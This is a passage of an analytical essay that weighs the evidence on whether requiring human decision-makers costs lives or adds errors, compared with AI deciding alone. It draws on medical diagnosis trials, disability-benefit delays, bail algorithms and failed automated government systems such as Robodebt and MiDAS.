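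In their editorial, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also object to how Newman-Toker's team counted cases. The main estimate includes diseases that a hospital listed after the principal reason for the stay. Missing one of these probably does less damage, and American hospitals have a financial incentive to list many. When Newman-Toker's team counted only principal diagnoses, the total fell to 549,000, which Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues consider closer to the truth. They would also prefer to say that errors contributed to the harm, since it is often hard to judge whether a correct diagnosis would have changed the outcome. They still think the problem is large enough to demand action.

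Emergency doctors have been much harsher about a related report, a 2022 federal review led by Newman-Toker that attributed 250,000 deaths a year to diagnostic errors in emergency departments. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) objected that the review's error rate came from three small studies with a total of 1,758 patients. One critic, Dr Glatter, told MDedge that the death figure was extrapolated from a single death in a Canadian hospital in 2004. His complaint is a good reason to distrust the 250,000 figure, but a weaker one to distrust the estimate of 795,000, which uses the review's miss rates for stroke and four other diseases but not the Canadian death.

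### Why the total is not the cost of requiring a doctor

Even if the figure of 795,000 is right, the avoidable harm from requiring a doctor must be much smaller. Some of these patients would have died or become disabled even with a prompt diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues say they do not know how many cases were preventable, though they cite evidence that patients do far better when doctors recognise a stroke at the first visit.

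Other diagnoses fail before anyone can reason about them, because the patient comes in late or cannot get an appointment, or because a test result is lost between two offices. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites research in which cognitive failures, such as faulty perception and bias, contributed to 74 per cent of diagnostic errors. Better reasoning would therefore not prevent roughly a quarter of errors, and it might not be enough where a doctor's mistake was only one of several causes.

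AI also makes errors, and the 795,000 figure covers missed diagnoses but not false alarms. A program could catch nearly every stroke by flagging everyone who felt dizzy, but this would lead to many needless scans and some needless treatment. Newman-Toker and colleagues say that exchanging missed diagnoses for false alarms in this way should not count as better diagnosis.

The biggest deduction is for harm that doctors could prevent with AI's help. A law that requires a doctor to decide still allows the doctor to consult AI first. If AI's advice would have prevented an error, the harm came from not using AI, and the hospital could start using it without any change in the law. The law is responsible only for the additional harm that AI would have prevented by deciding alone.

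### Breast screening in Sweden

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps with reading images comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy. The best-known of these trials, MASAI, assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10.

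*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and did 44 per cent less reading. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers as 82 and 93, or 12 per cent fewer with AI support. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had set out to show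 that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and they did.

With about 53,000 women in each group, the higher detection rate means roughly 75 extra cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers came to light over the next two years. Even a 35 per cent reduction would have meant only 33 fewer. So most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. Radiologists would presumably have found many of them at that screening, perhaps at a worse stage, while others might never have made the woman ill. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. Counting deaths would settle the question, but it would take many more years.

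Any reader, human or machine, can also find only so much in an old mammogram. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, radiologists saw nothing abnormal in the images of 82 women. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software gave its highest score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers, and the newer version did no better than the older one. Most of the cancers in these studies were therefore not clear cases of a human missing what a machine would have caught.

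MASAI compared mammogram readings by two radiologists with readings by one or two radiologists using AI. It is good evidence against insisting on two human readers for every mammogram, but it did not test AI reading alone. The reduced workload could also help patients. Gommers told AJMC that it might free radiologists for other tasks and shorten waiting times.

### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold.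 A yellow alert prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of congenital heart disease. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians graded a sample of the notes without knowing which officers had used it, and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. At that rate, if every Penda clinician used the tool, there would be about 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors in 400,000 visits a year. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which also selected the physicians. When staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared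 with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a randomised trial in the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers who had the tool. But treatment failure, which included death and continuing symptoms, occurred in 2.2 per cent of cases with AI and 2.0 per cent without.

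Michigan Public reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between clinics and between officers. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly, with one clinic supplying 1,088 of the AI patients and only 401 of the others. But the adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds of failure to 8 per cent higher. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit over two weeks is probably modest.

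The officers' freedom to ignore the tool may have weakened its effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 195 in full and disregarded 232. The panel judged 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a machine acting alone would have followed those too. GPT-4o was not the best model for the job even in 2025, and a newer one might do better.

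If American doctors could cut serious harm by 16 per cent, the amount by which Penda's officers cut diagnostic errors on paper, they would spare about 88,000 people a year on the lower estimate of 549,000, and 127,000 on the higher one. This assumption is very generous, because American hospitals differ a great deal from Nairobi clinics and no trial has shown that patients benefit to this extent. Even so, a rule requiring human decisions would not be responsible for the harm to these people, because Penda's officers still made every decision. The harm the rule does depends on how much better AI does alone than a doctor does with AI, which a separate set of trials examines.

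### Tests on written cases

The most striking results for AI come from written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system and a group of experienced generalist doctors each started from a few sentences about a patient, and could ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. A language model with the full case file answered their questions. MAI-DxO was right in 80 per cent of cases while spending about $2,400 per case, and in 85.5 per cent when the researchers allowed it to spend more on tests. The doctors averaged 20 per cent and spent $2,963 per case.

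MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, one of whom keeps a list of likely diseases while another argues against the most likely one. This arrangement mostly saves money. Without it, OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6 per cent of cases right, but at a cost of $7,850 per case. The researchers held back the 56 most recent cases until the system was finished, partly to check whether the models had memorised published answers.

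Putting these rates into the avoidable-harm formula would be a serious mistake. The doctors failed on 80 per cent of the cases because the journal publishes puzzles, and a generalist faced with one would normally call a specialist. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that in real life doctors miss about 11 per cent of dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers.

The test also removed most of what goes wrong in a clinic. The answers were prompt and in clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or not mention a medicine. If the published case did not include a test result, the language model made up a plausible one. Nobody treated the patients afterwards, so the test could not show whether a correct diagnosis helped them. It also could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with an ordinary headache, because every patient had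 something to diagnose.

### Laws that reserve medical decisions for people

On September 28, 2024, California enacted SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act. It applies to health insurers when they decide whether the treatment a doctor requests is medically necessary. Insurers may use software in these reviews, but it may not deny, delay or modify care by itself, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. A doctor or another qualified professional must make the final decision. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, AI can reinforce human bias and hide it under "the guise of mathematical neutrality". The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill. Doctors have an interest in keeping such decisions for themselves, but they are also the people whose requests insurers turn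 down.

A rule against letting software refuse insurance requests for treatment protects patients in a way that a rule against machine diagnosis does not. By the time an insurer reviews a request, a doctor has already examined the patient and proposed a treatment. If software wrongly refuses it, the patient loses care that the doctor thought necessary. If a human reviewer wrongly approves it, the insurer bears most of the cost, although unnecessary treatment can also hurt the patient. But if the law bans machine diagnosis, a patient whose disease the software would have recognised may go untreated.

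The California law could still harm patients if human reviewers were slower than software or wrongly refused more requests. Letting software approve requests but not refuse them would reduce that risk. Before the bill became law, the California State Senate described it as reserving denials, delays and modifications for professionals, which would allow automatic approvals. DLA Piper, in *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), interprets it more strictly, as reserving every decision about medical necessity for professionals.

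In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The trial is meant to help patients who have trouble getting renewals because doctors are scarce or expensive. A licensed professional must have originally prescribed the drug, and doctors review the system's output for the first 250 patients. The state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

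Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has since started an independent review. The 9 per cent disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the doctor may be wrong, or both answers may be acceptable. The figures don't cover patients who would have run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, whom the trial is meant to help. According to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the programme had blindsided them.

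### Patients without a doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. For people who cannot reach anyone with medical training, the alternative to AI is often no diagnosis. In these cases, h in the avoidable-harm formula is the harm from untreated illness or guesswork, so a machine could do much worse than a doctor and still help. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University, who was not involved in the Penda trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its biggest impact on timely access to care, perhaps by dealing with patients directly.

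The Kenyan studies do not test this, because every patient in both saw a clinician. The human-decision rule may also not be the main obstacle. A correct diagnosis of sepsis is of little use without antibiotics, and a village without a doctor may also lack a laboratory. Agweyu and colleagues cite research finding that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better care in existing clinics might therefore save more lives than AI diagnosis for people who never reach a clinic, though the remaining 40 per cent is still a very large number of deaths.

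An inaccurate diagnostic AI can also be worse than none. A mother who would have carried a feverish child to a distant hospital may stay at home if an app on her phone wrongly diagnoses a cold. Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, warned that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active".

Kenya long ago stopped requiring doctors for every consultation, which is why clinical officers run Penda's. That change kept a human in charge but accepted less training in exchange for more care. A similar trade with machines would be easiest to defend where there is no clinical officer either. A law could require a clinician's approval only where the patient can get it within a day or two, but this would give health ministries a reason to leave posts empty.

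## What do slow and inconsistent official decisions cost?

Officials can harm applicants by leaving their files unopened for months, or by deciding similar cases differently, so that the result depends on which official handles the file. Software could reduce both harms because it can work through a queue overnight and apply one standard to every file, but it can also repeat a single mistake tens of thousands of times.

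### Deaths among people waiting for disability benefits

The United States keeps unusually detailed records on delay in disability benefits. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays adults who cannot work because of a condition that will probably last at least a year or kill them. An examiner in a state office makes the first decision. Applicants who are refused can ask a different examiner to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then appeal to an appeals council and finally a federal court.

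Between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 people died while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal, according to *Social Security Disability* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That was about 1.2 per cent of the 9 million appeals filed. In *Testimony by Martin O'Malley*, the commissioner of the Social Security Administration in 2024 cited an estimate by the agency's chief actuary that about 30,000 people died waiting in 2023. That estimate includes people waiting for a first decision, whom GAO left out, as NOSSCR's *Deaths While Waiting for a Disability Decision* (2025) makes clear, so it does not show that deaths nearly tripled from the earlier average of about 10,000 a year.

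Both figures count people who died while waiting, whether or not the wait caused their deaths. GAO had no information on causes of death, and people who apply for disability benefits are often very ill. In 2017, those waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of other adults of the same age and sex. But people whom the SSA had recently approved died at almost four times the rate of those waiting for a hearing (3.56 per cent a year compared with 0.919 per cent). Examiners approve the sickest applicants first, so the difference between the two groups doesn't show how benefits or waiting affect survival.

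GAO also found that more applicants died when waits were longer. Of the people who applied in 2011 and appealed, 1.04 per cent died before a final decision, and the median wait was 572 days. For those who applied in 2015, the figures were 1.57 per cent and 839 days. A longer wait could raise the share without causing any deaths, because it gives people more time to die of whatever they already had. If applicants died at a constant rate and the delay did them no harm, a wait of 839 days would raise the share from 1.04 to about 1.53 per cent. That leaves only about 4 deaths in 10,000 appeals to explain, and an ageing group of applicants might account for those. The calculation is crude, and it leaves out anyone whose health the wait ruined but who died after the decision.

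The evidence for other harms from delay is stronger. David Autor, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand found that applicants who waited longer for a first decision worked and earned less for years afterwards. Alexander Gelber, Timothy Moore and Strand found that larger disability payments reduced deaths among beneficiaries with low incomes, so withholding payments for two years probably kills some people, though nobody knows how many.

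Of the completed appeals that GAO examined, 49 per cent ended with an award. The delay held back money these applicants were entitled to. The SSA may pay arrears, sometimes to the family of someone who has died, but arrears come too late to pay for medicine the applicant needed while waiting. A faster decision would have helped the other applicants much less, though an earlier refusal is of some use to a person deciding whether to look for work.

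### How much of the wait comes from requiring a human?

The queue for a first decision peaked at 1.26 million claims in June 2024. By mid-2026 it had fallen to 862,000, and the average wait from 233 days to 184, according to *Statement for the Record* by the current commissioner, Frank Bisignano (2026). In October, *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) put the backlog at 911,000. If that is the count at the end of the fiscal year, the queue grew again over the summer and is longer than the 885,000 recorded a year earlier.

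Hearings take an average of 266 days, down by more than 90 days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Celebrating 91 Years of Social Security* (2026). But the agency's budget request, *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, projected that the number of people waiting for a hearing would rise from 281,000 to 349,000 during fiscal 2026. Some members of Congress distrust the agency's service figures. Steven Horsford of Nevada said hearings in Las Vegas take nearly a year, News From The States reported.

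People made these decisions throughout, so requiring a human decision-maker cannot explain why waits rose and fell. In 2017, a first decision took 110 days. By 2024, it took 218 days, according to Urban Institute research reported by AARP, and the SSA's funding for customer service had fallen by 9.2 per cent in real terms. O'Malley (2024) blamed hiring freezes and the loss of staff, including at the state offices that decide claims.

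Staff numbers alone do not explain the recent improvement. The queue for first decisions shrank even as the Social Security Administration's full-time permanent staff fell by 15 per cent, to 48,430, according to an agency table that runs to spring 2026. That total excludes the state examiners. The agency's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that examiners now clear 13 per cent more cases a week and judges nearly 20 per cent more a day. The agency also expedited more than 150,000 cases under an authority that lets examiners decide certain claims.

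Staff spend little time working on a claim compared with how long the applicant waits. In fiscal 2025, state offices completed 276 cases per year of staff time, or about seven and a half hours per case if a working year has 2,080 hours. The average applicant waited 226 days. For most of that time, the file was in a queue or someone was waiting for a hospital to send records. Software that decided claims would need those records too. Robles (2026) reports in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* that the SSA is already shortening this part of the wait by expanding an electronic exchange that delivers medical records within seconds or minutes.

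Requiring a human decision-maker delays applicants by more than the seven and a half hours of work each claim takes, because there are too few examiners and claims have to queue. Software that needed ten minutes of staff time per claim would soon clear the queue, but so would more examiners. The state offices cost $2.64 billion in fiscal 2025. If output rose in proportion to spending, another $264 million a year would pay for about 236,000 more first decisions and clear the backlog in under four years. That is a small sum for programmes that paid out $185 billion in 2019, but unless Congress provides it, requiring a human does lengthen the queue.

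Appeals add far more time. Applicants who succeeded at the first decision waited about three months, while those who appealed a refusal waited more than two years, according to research that Michaud, Moore and Wiczer (2023) cite. A program that wrongly refused claims in seconds would send people into this slower queue, so getting more first decisions right could help applicants more than speed would. Faster decisions also wouldn't shorten the waits set by law. Most people who qualify for disability insurance must wait five months before payments begin and another two years for Medicare, the federal health insurance.

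Recent trials of AI in government offices mostly leave the decision with a person and reduce the work around it. In 2025, Britain's Home Office published an evaluation of two tools for asylum caseworkers. One summarised interview transcripts and saved 23 minutes per case, and the other searched for information about the applicant's country and saved 37 minutes. The Home Office removed about 9 per cent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Together, the two savings come to an hour per case, which is useful for an overworked office but far from making decisions instant.

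Los Angeles took a similar approach to building permits after the wildfires of January 2025. Residents can use software that checks their plans against building codes before they submit them, and city staff still issue the permit. This can save rounds of correction, during which the official waits for the applicant.

### The deaths blamed on slow drug approval

Economists made an earlier version of this argument about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may buy a new medicine. Milton Friedman argued that its officials have a strong incentive to delay, because they are blamed if they approve a drug that kills people, but hardly anyone connects the FDA with the deaths of people whom a delayed drug would have saved. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls these unnoticed deaths an "invisible graveyard."

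One way to estimate the deaths from delaying a drug is to multiply the lives it saves each year by the years of delay. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug then used in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. By that estimate, a three-year delay would lead to 30,000 deaths.

Practolol turned out to be a poor example because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other beta blockers did save many people after heart attacks. Wardell was therefore right about this type of drug in general, but approval is supposed to catch mistakes like his choice of practolol.

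Fast approval can also harm people. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, because FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of its safety. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 to 2004. FDA scientist David Graham estimated that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease.

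Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that a 1992 law that sped up drug approval saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. These figures support Friedman's side and imply that delay did kill people. But the law worked by charging drug companies fees and using the money to hire more reviewers, so the deaths resulted from having too few human officials. Software might shorten reviews further, but not the years of clinical trials that come before them.

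### Asylum judges who disagree

Hiring more staff would not reduce inconsistency and might increase it. The clearest American example is asylum, which protects people who would face persecution in their own country. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges in the same Miami court. Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of asylum with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another.

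Differences between applicants explain only part of such gaps. Federal auditors estimated in 2016 that the chance of asylum for an applicant with average characteristics would vary by 47 percentage points depending on the judge. The range was 57 points for applicants the government was already trying to deport.

Suppose the two Miami judges had received equally deserving applicants, and that each case had one right answer. They would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 cases, and one of them would have been wrong each time, so together they would have made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. We can calculate this high error rate without knowing which judge was better.

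A program that copied the stricter judge would be perfectly consistent, but it would deport many people whom the other judge would have protected, and some of them might be killed. To improve on the judges, a program would need data on which refusals were mistaken. There is no good record of these, because the government does not systematically track what happens to people after it deports them.

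### The New York bail study

Bail decisions leave a better record because courts track whether released defendants return. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and excluded race.

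"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" reports that an algorithm could reduce crime, measured as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Judges made their worst mistakes with the most dangerous defendants. They released nearly half of the 1 per cent whom the algorithm considered riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

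Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The algorithm learned only from people whom judges had released. A judge may have jailed a man because he was drunk or made threats in the courtroom, but the data don't include this, so the algorithm might rate him low-risk and release him.

Kleinberg and colleagues first avoided the problem by testing the algorithm only on decisions to jail more people. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The test worked like this:

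1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The court knows how all of them behaved.
2. Let the algorithm choose which of them to jail as well, starting with the riskiest.
3. Count no crime for those it jails, and use the court's records for the rest.
4. Compare the result with that of the stricter judges.

The algorithm reduced crime as much as the stricter judges did while jailing fewer than half as many additional people. This result doesn't depend on guesses about defendants the judges had jailed.

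The headline figures require guesses because they assume that the algorithm would release some defendants whom judges jailed. The researchers estimated how those defendants would have behaved by looking at released defendants with similar records. When they repeated the calculation on the assumption that the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, the benefits shrank but did not disappear. The evidence that judges choose badly is therefore strong, but 24.7 and 41.9 per cent are best read as estimates of what a court might gain if it followed the algorithm in every case. In practice, judges can overrule such advice and often do.

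Judges might also have good reasons for their decisions that the algorithm doesn't account for, such as sparing a parent from losing a job. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for such reasons. It checks whether a judge's decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions of risk, given private information and goals the judge may have. At least 20 per cent of New York judges failed the test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The others may have predicted well, or the test may have been too permissive to detect their mistakes. This is a much weaker case for replacing every judge than the headline figures suggest.

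Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, also points out that the same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York came from how judges decided, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time. That result depends on what the algorithm predicts, because a program trained to predict arrests can reproduce patterns in how the police make arrests.

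### What happened when governments automated decisions

The bail algorithm never decided a real case. Governments have put other automated systems to work on real people, sometimes with terrible results.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held figures for the whole year, so the system divided annual income by 26. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits, correctly reporting no income while she claimed. The system would count her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the government would demand money back.

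Officials had previously checked such discrepancies by asking employers for payslips, and handled about 20,000 a year. The automated system could send 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

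The lack of a human check was largely to blame here, because checking a single payslip would have exposed many of the false debts. But people had designed the calculation, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it was unlawful. For years, senior officials had the power to stop the scheme and did not use it. Better AI might not have helped either, since a far more capable system would also have divided by 26 if instructed to.

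People were involved at nearly every stage of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores. On their own initiative, officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they suspected the agencies that supplied the childminders.

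The authority could demand a full year's allowance back over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Officials used the model to help choose whom to investigate, and its selections were unfair. But officials and judges did most of the harm after that, so requiring a human decision would have changed little.

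Michigan came closest to removing people from decisions altogether. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared claims with employers' records and could issue fraud accusations without anyone looking at the file. It sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. Meanwhile, it had cut about a third of its staff. Around 40,000 people were falsely accused before the state stopped the automatic decisions in 2015.

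The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. MiDAS alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44 per cent of those, about 10,000, were also wrong. The agency had not assigned cases to the two groups at random, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference in error rates.

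## Does giving a human the final say prevent errors or add them?

After scandals like the one in Michigan, lawmakers often compromise by having a machine recommend and a person decide. Keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). But reviewers reject some of the machine's correct answers along with the wrong ones, and in many experiments this has lowered overall accuracy.

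### When overruling a machine improves accuracy

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A human reviewer checks them all, corrects 30 of the 100 errors and reverses 60 of the 900 correct answers. That leaves 870 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent.

This reviewer isn't guessing. He overrules 30 per cent of the machine's wrong answers and fewer than 7 per cent of its right ones. But there are nine times as many right answers to spoil, so he would have to overrule wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones to do any good. If a is the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and r the share of its correct answers that he reverses, the final say improves accuracy only when

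c × (1 − a) > r × a

To prevent more errors than they add, someone reviewing the decisions of a machine that is 60 per cent accurate has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. If the machine is 99 per cent accurate, they have to be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who was useful when an office first bought its software may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if they have not become any worse at the job.

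How good the result looks also depends on the comparison. If the reviewer would have got 80 per cent right alone, 87 per cent is an improvement, and a hospital could truthfully report that AI had made its staff more accurate. But the harm done by requiring his approval depends on how the machine would have done without him, and compared with that he causes 30 extra errors.

### Experiments on people working with AI

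*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this question before chatbots became common, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the review expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

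When AI was better than people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54, but when people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One research team found the same pattern when it ran the same experiment on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. If so, giving people the final say works best on tasks they already do well.

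Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Rules requiring human decision-makers mostly cover choices between options, such as whether to release a defendant or approve a claim, so the results on creative tasks do little to support them.

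In October 2026, the same three researchers published a second review, covering 420 papers on generative AI, and found the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, this time by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only about 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better partner also relies on just 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Still, the two reviews found effects in the same direction despite having almost no studies in common.

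In both reviews, results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The second review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both answered the whole question. That is a reason to doubt the usual design, in which a machine produces a complete answer and a person checks it. In the first review, more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's input.

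### Trials with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a small trial from late 2023 that did much to start the argument about doctors. The researchers gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

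This result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is several generations old and 29 of the 50 doctors had used such a model less than once a month or never. Goh and colleagues also warned against reading the result as an argument for diagnosis without doctors, since human clinicians had already chosen and summarised the facts of each case.

Later trials found that AI does help doctors who are trained to use it or who follow a process designed for working with it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases but had the doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assess the patient. The AI then wrote a comparison showing where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 per cent (the paper gives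 both figures), which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. In a trial of 58 doctors in Pakistan, those using GPT-4o averaged 71 per cent and the others 43 per cent, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran it. All the doctors had first been trained to use such models, as described in an earlier account of the trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*.

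The most useful data on letting doctors override a program come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatologists multiple-choice questions, showed them a program's answers with sources, and let them change their answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers.

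Doctors who had the final say did better than unaided doctors, but worse than the program alone. According to the published counts, the program was right on 644 of the 736 occasions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors' final answers avoided 31 of its 92 errors, a respectable third, but departed from 67 of its 644 correct answers, which left them about five percentage points below the program. This result is close to the invented example above.

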